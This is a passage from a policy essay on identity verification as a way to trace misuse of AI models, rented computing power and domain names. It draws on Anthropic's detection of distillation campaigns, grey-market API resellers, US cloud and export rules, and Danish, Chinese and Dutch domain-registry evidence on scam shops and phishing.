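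Anthropic's tracing method is especially relevant to the design of a KYC duty because, in its published description, the names on the accounts played no part. Anthropic relied on internet addresses, technical details attached to each request, and tips from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and request details led Anthropic to particular researchers there. Request details in Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the activity against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

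The evidence is Anthropic's own, and the post describes the request details without reproducing them. But the method makes sense, because these organisations made a great many requests over a long time and left patterns. Someone who makes one fake picture leaves no comparable pattern.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters used most. Identity checks would probably have worked mainly by making the operation more visible, and only a little by producing true names. If each of the 24,000 accounts had needed a different real person with a passport, and each person had charged $50 (an invented price), the bill would have been $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges, which an AI company could afford. Finding 24,000 willing people would be harder. A reseller who used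 only 500 would have to push an average of 32,000 exchanges through each account instead of about 670, and traffic that concentrated is much easier to notice.

### The grey market in resold access

Copying by rival laboratories is only one use of these resellers. Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published by ChinaTalk, argues that Anthropic misread what it had found. It describes a much larger market behind the handful of laboratories, advertised openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, where ordinary Chinese developers buy access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Chinese users call the sellers "transfer stations". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* attributes the low prices to stolen credentials, cheaper models passed off as Claude, and the sale of customers' prompts and answers as training data.

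Okta found more than half a dozen such services advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms, with discounts of 70% to 90%. One says on its website that it collects accounts that come with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gave new customers, and sends each buyer's request through one of them. Buyers pay 5% to 15% of the official price, in cryptocurrency. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service, which said it relied on credit meant for startups, also had fewer than 1,000 users. These are small businesses, but Okta thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger.

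An investigator who traces a harmful output to one of these resellers finds a pooled account that somebody opened in bulk. The reseller may not know the user's name either, since many resellers do not ask for personal information. But it sees every prompt it passes on, including those from customers who use the service for privacy, and it has a commercial reason to keep them. If police reached the operator, they might find a fuller record of each customer's requests than the provider has.

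Reaching the operator takes the same work as finding any anonymous website owner. Before publishing, Okta reported one of the services to Cloudflare, a content delivery company, which put a phishing warning in front of the service's main site. As of 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against another address the service used.

Companies have other ways besides identity documents to stop the bulk sign-ups that keep the pools full. At one AI video company with a free trial, Okta counted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, an average of more than 400 each. Okta recommends passkeys, which tie an account to a physical device, and says it has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. It sells this technology, so it has a commercial interest in recommending it. Still, passkeys make bulk accounts expensive without requiring a passport. They contain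 no names, so they would reduce the number of false accounts without helping anyone trace the ones that remain.

### Getting as far as the end user

A lawmaker who wants to reach the people behind apps and resellers has three main options.

One option is to make resellers and app makers carry out the checks themselves, since only they deal with the end user. Providers could enforce the rule through their contracts. Anthropic, for example, already has the right to approve or refuse resale and to suspend a customer over a user's conduct. Authorised resellers and large apps could probably manage the checks. Grey-market sellers would ignore the rule, as they ignore the existing ban. Most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues studied had anonymous operators, and sellers who hide their own identities are not going to check those of their buyers.

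The burden would fall instead on honest small developers. If a recipe app with a chat feature has to check passports, thousands of small companies will each hold identity documents, most of them less securely than Persona does, and each company will be another place where a breach can happen. Ansari cites related work on developers who adapt other companies' models, which argues that voluntary guidance and duties on the original model's developer should come before direct regulation of downstream firms.

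Under a lighter duty, app makers would have to keep records but not check anyone's identity. An app could give each user a random code and attach it to every request that user makes. If the provider found scam letters in its logs, it could send the attached code to the developer in Leeds, who could look up that user's email address, payment and connection history. The provider would never learn the names of the other users. The app would have to keep its list of codes at least as long as the provider keeps its logs, or the developer might be unable to match a code to a user.

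This depends on the app maker being honest, since a dishonest one can invent the codes or give one user a new code for every request. But the provider can at least ask the app maker, as its customer, to identify itself, and an app whose codes never repeat would look odd. For ordinary apps, record-keeping seems to offer the most help with tracing for the least intrusion.

Identity checks would make ordinary people easier to monitor. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and a record that ties each question to a user is sensitive even without an identity document. When Anthropic began its checks, some users on X compared them to *1984*, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Others have criticised Persona's data retention, and the fact that Peter Thiel has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Ansari argues more generally that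 monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is and to meet legal and safety obligations. In its commercial terms, it also promises to notify business customers of any legal demand for their confidential information, unless the law forbids it, and to help them narrow the demand. Those terms do not cover consumers.

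The remaining option is to verify only people who want risky capabilities or use the service in unusual volumes, so most users would not be checked. Providers already do some of this. OpenAI ties its checks to particular models and features. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let specialists apply to use Claude with adjusted safeguards. Providers have good reason to ask who wants help finding security holes in software, and people doing that work have a professional reason to give their names.

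Usage volume is a poor trigger for identity checks. The accounts in Anthropic's February case averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit low enough to catch them would also catch many paying customers. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for synchronized prompts of the same kinds across hundreds of accounts, so the trigger would have to be coordination between accounts, not the volume of any one account.

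Both triggers suit misuse that needs a dangerous skill or many requests, but harassment and small-scale fraud usually need neither. Whoever made the fake picture of the headteacher taking a bribe needed only one request to an ordinary image model, so neither trigger would have given the provider a reason to ask for a name.

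## Identity checks by companies that rent out computing power

The operator of the nurse's nudify site probably runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, so no model provider could have checked their identity. The company that rents out the machine could do so, and US officials have wanted cloud companies to check their customers' identities since at least 2021. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required some data centres to investigate who owns their customers. But nearly all of this policy began with worries about foreign hackers or about customers renting thousands of chips, and the site's operator may need only one chip.

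### Checking the largest customers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make compute providers, mainly the big cloud companies, identify any customer using enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable model that might be dangerous. At the time, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips could still rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim hoped to catch organisations linked to China's military, and to warn the government when any developer, American or foreign, was about to make a sudden advance.

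The check would begin when the customer's chips had performed a set number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total from the bill without looking at the customer's data. They would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it without passing the check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either a tiny fraction of that amount or far more.

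A customer over the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, birth date, nationality, home address and government ID number of every beneficial owner. The provider would check these against official registers, ask what the computing was for and who was sub-renting it, and keep a record of each customer it served or refused. It would also report customers who fitted a government high-risk profile, such as those with unexplained funding or traffic from a country of concern. Egan and Heim expected some customers to split a project between several providers to stay under the threshold. They suggested that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a technique that reveals only the entries two lists have in common.

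That file would solve most of the nurse's problem, but nobody would open one on her operator. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, renting one chip for a year costs $17,520, or about 0.035% of GPT-4's estimated training cost. Egan and Heim accept that the strict check would miss harmful models that need little computing power. They argue that a threshold low enough to catch every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

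They briefly mention a lighter option, in which every cloud customer would pass a basic identity check and only the largest would face the full investigation. This would cover the nurse's operator, but they do not say what the basic check would include.

Heim, Egan and colleagues widened the argument a year later in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between the government and AI developers. Providers would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by withdrawing service. A government can't recall a chip once it has been sold abroad, as Egan and Heim had pointed out, but a provider can switch off a rented one at any time.

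Verifying how customers use rented computing power is the hardest part. Many customers pay for privacy, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Tracing a deployer requires much less, because an investigator who already has a server's address only needs the provider to say who was renting it on a given day.

### The rule proposed in 2024

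On his last full day in office in January 2021, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies. The department proposed them three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It describes a problem similar to the attribution gap. Foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack, and move to new ones before anyone can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers who may not record who their customers are, in which case a court order won't help police identify the hackers.

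The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. The identity checks would have applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. Each US provider would have had to run a customer identification programme and make sure its foreign resellers verified their own foreign customers.

According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud, hosting and domain companies, the programme would have collected each foreign customer's or beneficial owner's full name, home address, payment details and phone number. It would also have collected the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the date and time of each visit. These access records might be more useful for tracing than the name, because one careless login from a home connection could identify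 an operator who had signed up with a stolen passport. They would not help if the operator always used an anonymising service.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a separate reporting duty from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Providers would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have had to identify the customer, and foreign resellers would have had to send the same information to their US supplier. Someone running a ready-made image model on one rented chip is not training such a model, so this duty would not have applied to the nurse's operator.

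The identity programme might have applied, though unevenly. According to the coalition, the proposal's commentary counted content delivery networks as covered services but left out domain name registration. On that reading, Cloudflare, which delivered more than half of the nudify sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample, would have had to verify any foreign operators of those sites. Namecheap would not have had to verify anyone for registering a domain name.

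The proposal excluded domestic customers because the 2021 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Under the draft text, once a provider had verified that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, none of the other requirements applied to the account.

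The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that a provider can't know which customers are foreign until it has checked everyone, so Americans would have had to prove who they were too. The coalition argued that this went beyond the emergency law. Checking Americans would also have helped less with tracing than it appears, because providers would have had no duty to keep the records.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the training reports but did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so the identity programme kept its legal basis. The November 2026 export rule amends different parts of the regulations and does not finalise the identity proposal. Cloud companies do not have to follow the proposal until the department publishes a final version,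 which would appear under docket DOC-2021-0007.

### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked the department to withdraw the proposal. The coalition had an interest in the outcome because many of its members would have had to pay for the checks, but several of its arguments apply to any rule of this kind.

The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison is weak because a document-and-selfie check of one person takes much less work than a bank's review, which can involve tracing ownership through several companies.

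The coalition's point about set-up costs is stronger. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build a programme. The department assumed each provider would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. For a provider at the top of that range, $1 million spread over five years adds $200 to the cost of each new account, about five times the department's figure for the check itself. A small provider could buy the service from a specialist, as Anthropic does, but it would still have to rebuild its sign-up process.

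The coalition also complained that it was unclear whom the rule covered. The definition depended on whether a customer could run software that was "not predefined", a phrase the department did not explain. The coalition feared that the rule would cover blogs and folders of family photos. The fear was plausible, since the Motion Picture Association, whose members have a separate interest in identifying anonymous website owners, had argued for reading the definition broadly enough to include web hosting and domain registration. The department's lowest estimate was that the rule would affect 25 companies, but the coalition thought a Census category with more than 17,000 was a closer match.

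On privacy, the coalition's best example was people living under repressive governments who use American services to avoid being watched. The checks would apply to them because they are foreign, and a provider unable to verify them might have to turn them away. Other customers would move to foreign providers that asked fewer questions. American companies would lose business, and tracing would be harder when customers moved to less cooperative countries, because US courts could no longer obtain their email addresses and payment records.

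Finally, the coalition argued that the checks would do little to stop criminals, who could use stolen identities, route their activity through a hacked server, or rent computing power abroad. It relied on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee concluded that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and might enlarge the market for fake identities.

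This is the most serious objection, but the committee also said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its conclusion was an expert judgement without measurements. The committee was also considering the amount of abuse, and an identity rule could help police name some of the attackers even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The coalition is right that the department had no evidence that it would do so either.

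Supporters responded to some of these objections. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters on an earlier notice in 2021 generally favoured verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted record-keeping across a broad range of services. The Bureau said its standards took account of a provider's size, complexity and risk, and it offered an exemption to companies with a good programme for preventing abuse. Egan and Heim add that companies already have ownership documents available because banks require them. This is a fair point about firms that spend millions on computing, but it doesn't apply to a student who wants to rent one chip for a weekend.

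None of the supporters' answers deals with careful criminals, who will probably get past any check a cloud company can afford. But many operators are less careful. One of the busiest nudify sites, for example, had a company registration at a home address in Norwich. Knowing how many operators would make similar mistakes when renting a server would settle the argument, but nobody in this dispute had that figure.

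### The export rule of November 2026

Until November, US export law mostly did not cover rented computing. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a chip could use the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

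The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. The Bureau considers applications case by case.

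"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation chips can do each second. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the total counts chips at one data centre or across several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over connected buildings. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get the licence they need to continue. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

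The same rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports.

A data centre can't comply without knowing its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence", including a search for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the listed countries. If a customer is registered in Singapore, the data centre has to trace the company's ownership to its ultimate parent. It also has to ask who uses any capacity that its customers rent out again, because the rule covers indirect access. An earlier export rule, published in the Federal Register in January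 2026, made "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" a condition of some chip sales to China, to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

These checks resemble a bank's, but their aim is export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The data centre needs to know which country the customer's parent company belongs to. Once it establishes that the parent is Norwegian, for example, the check has served its purpose, even if the person who rented the servers gave a false name.

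### How much harm fits under the threshold

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the server version of its H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 chips. Suppose one chip takes three seconds to make an image, which is reasonable for the kind of model a nudify site uses. It can then make 28,800 images a day. A company in an arms-embargoed country could rent 758 H100s, just under the threshold, and make nearly 22 million images a day.

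No nudify site needs anything like that much computing power. The 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied had more than 40 million visitors a month between them. If 40 million visitors each made one image a month, the sites would together need about 46 chips running around the clock. Ten images each would take about 460 chips, and a single operator would account for only a small share of them. The Bureau lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers that led it to act, but a small propaganda operation that makes pictures or short texts could also run on a few chips.

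A lower threshold would not solve the problem unless it was close to zero, because an operator who can run an entire business on one chip would still fall below it. That operator would not even face the inconvenience of splitting up orders, as bank customers do when they split up deposits to avoid reports.

The table applies the three schemes to four invented customers. The strict version of Egan and Heim's proposal is the one with the compute threshold.

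| Customer | Egan and Heim, strict version | Identity checks proposed in 2024 | Export rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Once its total use passes the threshold, if the provider is covered | Yes, if it rents from a US provider or a foreign reseller of one | Yes, and the data centre needs a licence |
| Nudify operator in Serbia renting one chip from a US provider | No | Yes | No |
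| Nudify operator in Ohio renting one chip from a US provider | No | Checked, but no duty to keep the record | No |
| Nudify operator in Serbia renting one chip from a Dutch provider | No | No | No |

Only the 2024 proposal would have produced a usable record of any of the three nudify operators, and it would have done so for just one. It would have covered that operator because its identity checks applied no matter how much computing power a customer rented. It would have missed the operator in Ohio because the emergency law behind it does not cover domestic customers. Including them would probably take an act of Congress.

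The operator using the Dutch provider is harder to reach. The export rule applies to chips in data centres worldwide because the United States controls the technology in the chips, and the US government could in principle make basic identity checks a condition of receiving them. Enforcing this for every customer of every data centre would be an enormous job, and image models also run on ordinary gaming cards.

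A rule without a compute threshold needs some other limit, or it will cover the family photo folders that worried the coalition. It could be limited by type of service. A rule that applied only to renting out AI chips would exclude blogs, email and most websites, but would still cover an operator who used a single chip for a day.

The price of the check matters more for honest customers than for operators like the nurse's. At $2 an hour, a student who rents a chip for a weekend pays $96, and a $39 check would add about 40% to the bill. A nudify operator who charges a dollar a picture would earn it back after 39 pictures, which the chip can make in about two minutes. It would help the student if companies checked each customer once and spread the cost over later rentals, or if they accepted a bank card as proof of identity for small amounts.

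The provider would also have to keep records of who rented each address and when. It can't search for the nurse's picture as a model provider might, so an investigator would have to get the real server's address, often from a delivery company like Cloudflare, and ask the provider who was renting it on the day the picture was made. Cloud companies constantly reassign addresses, so if the provider deleted these records after a month, a copy of the operator's passport would be no more useful than it would have been in the headteacher's case.

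## What identity checks did for domain names

Domain registries have tried everything from strict identity checks to almost none, with very different results.

### Details the registrants typed in

For most of the domain market's history, registrants typed in their own names and addresses, and few sellers checked them. ICANN hired NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to measure how accurate the records were. NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) examined a sample of 1,419 records from the five largest generic endings, including .com and .org. It checked whether the postal address was deliverable, whether an independent source linked the name to that address, and whether the registrant confirmed by phone that they owned the domain and that every detail was right.

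Only 22.8% of records passed all three tests, and 7.8% failed all of them. Honest registrants could fail the strict tests if they had an unlisted number or disliked surveys. When NORC forgave small errors and accepted registrants it had traced by other routes, the share that passed rose to 46.5%. One registrant gave an address on Mucky Road, Mucksville, and another typed "self" in the name field because the domain name already contained their full name.

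NORC's interviewers spoke to 529 registrants, and none denied owning the domain. The researchers found no stolen identities, and suggested that nobody needed to steal one because the registration form accepted any name. A seller who asks for proof of identity gives people who want to hide a reason to steal one.

An accurate record might still not identify anyone. The address could be a post office box, and NORC thought even a pair of initials might satisfy the registrar's contract. Privacy services had the highest share of accurate records, because they truthfully gave their own names and addresses. A later survey, reported by the trade news site Domain Incite, found that 97% of records had at least one working phone number or email address, but did not check who owned those numbers and addresses.

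*Fake-Shops* (2018), a report by Germany's consumer advice centres (Verbraucherzentralen), describes a trace that failed partly because the registration record was false. A local branch of a cycling club gave up the domain adfc-moers.de, and someone else registered it and advertised brand-name clothing there. The street in the new holder's record did not exist in that town. Prosecutors in Duisburg closed the case in May 2018 because nobody with the registered name lived at the address and the server was in the United States. The club could not sue either, since it had nowhere to deliver the papers. DENIC, the .de registry, had the right to cancel a registration with false details but did not use it. When the consumer centres tested DENIC and its Austrian counterpart, both accepted false details without checking them.

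### How the Danish registry checked

From March 2015, Denmark's registry, DK Hostmaster (now Punktum dk), matched Danish customers against the national population and company registers and posted each registrant a letter. The match proved that the named person existed, but not that this person was the one applying. If a fraudster used a real Dane's details, the registry relied on the victim to open the letter and complain.

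Meanwhile fake shops were multiplying, many of them selling counterfeit branded goods. The registry handed 700 domain names to the police for seizure in 2016 and 918 in the first ten months of 2017, according to *Fighting online crime is a long and tough battle*, a newspaper article by Truelsen, the registry's chief executive.

In November 2017 the registry began requiring Danish customers to log in with NemID, the national electronic identity (since replaced by MitID). Knowing someone's name and address was no longer enough to register a domain as that person.

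Foreigners generally had no such login, so the registry scored the risk of each application. DIFO's *Increase trust*, a 2018 presentation by the organisation behind the registry, lists what went into the score: international sources on spam and other abuse, the circumstances of the registration, and lessons from more than 2,000 seizures. No-risk and low-risk names worked at once, but the holder of a low-risk name had 30 days to prove their identity. A high-risk name did not work until the holder had proved their identity. The registry deleted the name of anyone who failed to send valid documents.

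Danish law required the registry to know who held each domain name, so it could remove a shop's domain for lack of identification without examining whether the shop's shoes were fake.

Punktum dk has since changed some of the details, and its *Data and ID verification of registrants* sets out the current ones. Every new Danish registrant still has 30 days to log in. A foreigner whom the risk system flags has 25 days to send photo identification, proof of address and a selfie, while a foreign company sends two official documents and proof of address. If they miss the deadline, the registry suspends the name and cancels it after 30 days unless the holder has passed the check by then. A foreigner whom the system does not flag only has to click a link in an email.

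### The fall in scam shops

DIFO published three counts of suspected scam shops, the first two in *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* and the third in *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

| When | Suspected scam shops | Share of active .dk shops |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 3,075 | 6.73% |
| End of March 2018 | 475 | 1.03% |
| Later, after stricter checks on foreigners | About 50 | 0.12% |

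The total works out to about 46,000 active shops in each of the first two rows, so there is no sign that the checks drove away large numbers of honest shops.

By June 2018 the registry had removed 3,816 names because their holders had not documented their identity. According to a footnote in the presentation, only four of the holders had sent documents that the registry rejected. The rest apparently never answered, so the registry got rid of the shops without learning who ran them.

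The registry deleted 3,816 names, more than the number of suspected shops in the first count, so some were not on that list. Some of these were probably new scam registrations, and others may have belonged to honest people who missed an email. The presentation does not distinguish between the two groups.

### Did the checks cause the fall?

DIFO, which had an interest in favorable results, commissioned the counts from a consultant. The consultant counted shops suspected of infringing trademarks and similar rights, not shops that a court had found to be fraudulent. There was no comparison group, so something else might have reduced the numbers over the same months.

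Police seizures are one possible explanation for the fall of 2,600 names. The registry had been handing over about 92 names a month in 2017, and five more months at that rate would have removed about 460, less than a fifth of the fall.

The Netherlands offers a partial comparison, because the number of fake shops under .nl fell steeply from January 2018 without a general identity check. Moura reports in *Detecting and Taking Down Fraudulent Webshops at the .nl ccTLD* that staff at SIDN, the .nl registry, used a tool that searched page titles for lists of brand names and found 12,000 suspicious sites. They told the registrars, who suspended many of the sites. But the sellers then stopped putting brand names in their titles, and the tool no longer found them. A second tool, based on registration patterns, flagged 1,407 more sites, and reviewers confirmed that 894 were malicious.

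The Danish count could have suffered from the same problem if the shops had changed their appearance between surveys. That is unlikely to explain most of the fall, since thousands of names were deleted because their holders failed the check. The two countries also diverged afterwards. *Fake webshops taken off line much sooner* reports that SIDN had more than 5,000 fake shops taken down in 2018, and SIDN reported another 4,340 in 2019. The Dutch zone is much larger and takedowns don't measure how many shops remain online, but sellers evidently kept coming back to .nl.

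Abuse of .dk has apparently stayed low. In its report on 2025, Punktum dk says it contacted 953 registrants about suspected abuse, out of about 1.3 million names, though this is again self-reported.

### Where the sellers went

A fall under one domain ending does little for shoppers if the same sellers reopen under another. Nobody appears to have tracked whether the Danish shops did this, but they could have moved to other countries' endings. A 2017 study by the EU's intellectual property office had already found the same practice in Sweden, Germany, Britain and Spain. Securing Industry reported that a close look at 40 cases suggested one or a few businesses were behind what looked like thousands of unrelated shops.

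In June 2018, seven months after the Danish checks began, the German consumer centres ran automated searches for pages built like one known fake shop and found more than a million web addresses, mostly under .de. One shop can have many addresses, and without an earlier count nobody can tell whether any had moved from Denmark.

Danish internet providers must block sites when a court orders it. Of the 3,578 names on their blocklists, 1,009 end in .com and only seven in .dk. This fits the idea that abuse moved to other domains, but the lists are skewed, because the police can have a .dk name seized at the registry and so have less need to block it. *Safe online shopping*, published by the .dk registry, Punktum dk, warns that fake shops still cheat thousands of Danes every year.

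The best evidence on displacement comes from China. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan, about 12 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009 the Chinese registry began requiring formal paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals. The lowest price rose to about $10. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues used three collections of spam and a blocklist to track the domains that spam emails advertised from November 2009 to March 2010.

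Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately. They kept using .cn names in their emails for about six more weeks, probably from a stockpile, and then switched to Russia's .ru within a single week. The total volume of spam did not change. A security company later found that .ru accounted for a third of the different domains it saw in spam, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

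China changed the price of its domain names and the paperwork for registering them at the same time, so nobody can tell which change drove the spammers out. The spammers could switch to cheap domain names elsewhere, so one registry's rules did not help the people receiving their emails.

### What attracts phishers

Denmark and China are single cases. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared many registrars and domain endings in a study of phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords and other personal details. ICANN funded the project, and ICANN staff helped to run it.

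They started with 534,000 web addresses that phishing blocklists had recorded between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, they kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when listed and that a registrar or registry shut down within a month. After matching these to data on prices and services, they had 14,474 malicious domains across 31 registrars, which they compared with about 15,400 harmless ones.

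They recorded 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, such as prices, payment methods, free extras, checks on customers and the speed of takedowns. They then merged or dropped features until 14 remained, and fitted two models.

The first model predicts the number of phishing names for each pairing of a registrar with an ending, such as GoDaddy and .com. It has the form

ln(expected number) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

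where each x is a feature. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the expected number by eᵇ. Registration restrictions have a coefficient of −1.005, and e⁻¹·⁰⁰⁵ is about 0.37, so pairings with restrictions have about 63% fewer phishing names, other features being equal. The second model estimates the odds that a given name is malicious, which shows whether a feature attracts phishers more than it attracts everyone else.

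| Feature | Number of phishing names | Odds that a name is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Price one dollar lower | 6.6% more | No clear difference |
| Discount one dollar larger | 49% more | 1.3% higher |
| Software can open accounts or register names | 401% more | No clear difference |
| Free web hosting | 88% more | No clear difference |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | 70% fewer | No clear difference |
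| Registration restrictions | 63% fewer | 19% lower |

In *INFERMAL*'s model, the 49% applies to advertised discounts, and an ordinary price difference of a dollar has a much smaller effect. People often quote the figure as the effect of a dollar off the price, as the paper's opening summary does. The hosting estimate is also shaky, since free hosting was available for only 254 of the 14,474 malicious registrations.

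Nosyk and colleagues combined 14 kinds of restriction in the variable behind the 63%, including proof of identity, local residence, membership of a profession, limits on content and bans on certain nationalities. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks. The first model also leaves out how many names each pairing sells in total. An ending open only to lawyers will have few phishing names partly because it has few names of any kind.

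The 19% in the second model is therefore a better guide. If half the names in a group are malicious, cutting the odds by 19% lowers the share to about 45%. That drop is worthwhile but modest, and much smaller than the Danish one. Checking an email address or phone number made no clear difference to the odds.

In *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), ICANN stressed that the figures are correlations and would change if the model included other factors. The data show what a registrar offered, not whether a phisher used it. ICANN also cautioned that no single feature decides how much abuse a domain ending attracts. Yet the document describes the 63% as the drop at registrars that use identity verification, registration delays or business-customer checks, a narrower description than what Nosyk and colleagues measured.

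ICANN's most useful comparison is between .dk and .cn. Both check identity, but .dk has little abuse while .cn is still among the most abused domain endings. Liu and colleagues saw spammers abandon .cn within weeks, but the effect evidently did not last. ICANN attributes the difference between .dk and .cn to how well a registry runs its checks and to the wider setting. It also expects some attackers to use stolen documents.

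### The EU duty to verify

Article 28 of the NIS2 directive, an EU cybersecurity law from 2022, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete registration data and to have procedures for verifying it. Because this duty applies across the EU, it could reduce displacement. Nosyk and colleagues read the directive as requiring verification of at least one means of contact. On that reading, a seller could comply by checking that an email address works, the kind of check that made no clear difference in their second model.

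*DK NIS2*, a guide from the domain wholesaler OpenSRS, describes Denmark's stricter rules for .dk domains, which apply from 14 January 2026. Registrants must keep their name, postal address, email address and phone number accurate. They must also give a tax, company or personal identification number. The registry checks this number against official records where it can, then locks it. Changing the registration data can trigger a new identity check, depending on the risk.

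Punktum dk also runs a full identity check when it finds abuse on a name whose holder it has not verified. It planned to cut the time allowed in such cases from 30 days to 10 or fewer. A phisher can collect passwords within hours, so even a ten-day limit leaves time to do harm. The EU duty also does not stop a seller of fake shoes from moving to a domain ending run from outside the Union.

### What carries over to models and computing power

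The Danish identity check affected a business that needed thousands of cheap domain names. The resellers who opened thousands of Claude accounts have similar economics, and free credit for new accounts helps them roughly as discounts help phishers. Limiting that credit might give a provider some of the benefit Denmark got from its check, but it would also inconvenience honest customers.

The operator in the nurse's case needs only one domain name and one rented machine, so forging or borrowing a single identity is feasible. We can learn little about such an operator from the Danish figures. If the site did fail a check, the Danish evidence suggests that it would most likely lose its machine and the nurse would still not know who ran it.

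Most sellers of model access and computing power have customers all over the world, so they face the problem .dk had with foreigners. The registry could learn what a bad application looked like from more than 2,000 seized names. A large model provider can learn from the accounts it has banned, but a small company that rents out chips may have banned almost none.

Moving is probably easier for someone who rents computing power than it was for the shops. Moura found that 80% of the suspicious .nl names were expired ones that the sellers had registered again, which let them exploit the trust the old sites had earned, and a seller who loses such a name loses that trust. An image site can switch to another compute provider and keep its address, and its customers may not notice. Customers of the strongest closed models have fewer places to go because only a few companies make such models, but they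 can still use a reseller or a weaker open-weight model.

The Danish deadlines would also be too long to prevent much of the harm people do with models. A scam shop has to stay online to make money, so deleting it after a month still cuts off its income, but whoever made the fake picture of the headteacher was finished after one request. For that kind of misuse, the only Danish rule that would have made any difference is the one requiring high-risk applicants to prove their identity before the service works.

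## Getting a hidden identity disclosed

If the image site in the nurse's case had bought its domain name from a company that checks passports, the company would know who ran the site. The nurse would still have to persuade the company to give her the name, or find someone with the power to order it to. Domain registrars have dealt with requests like hers since 2018, and they have turned down most of those sent through ICANN's central channel.

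### From public records to hidden ones

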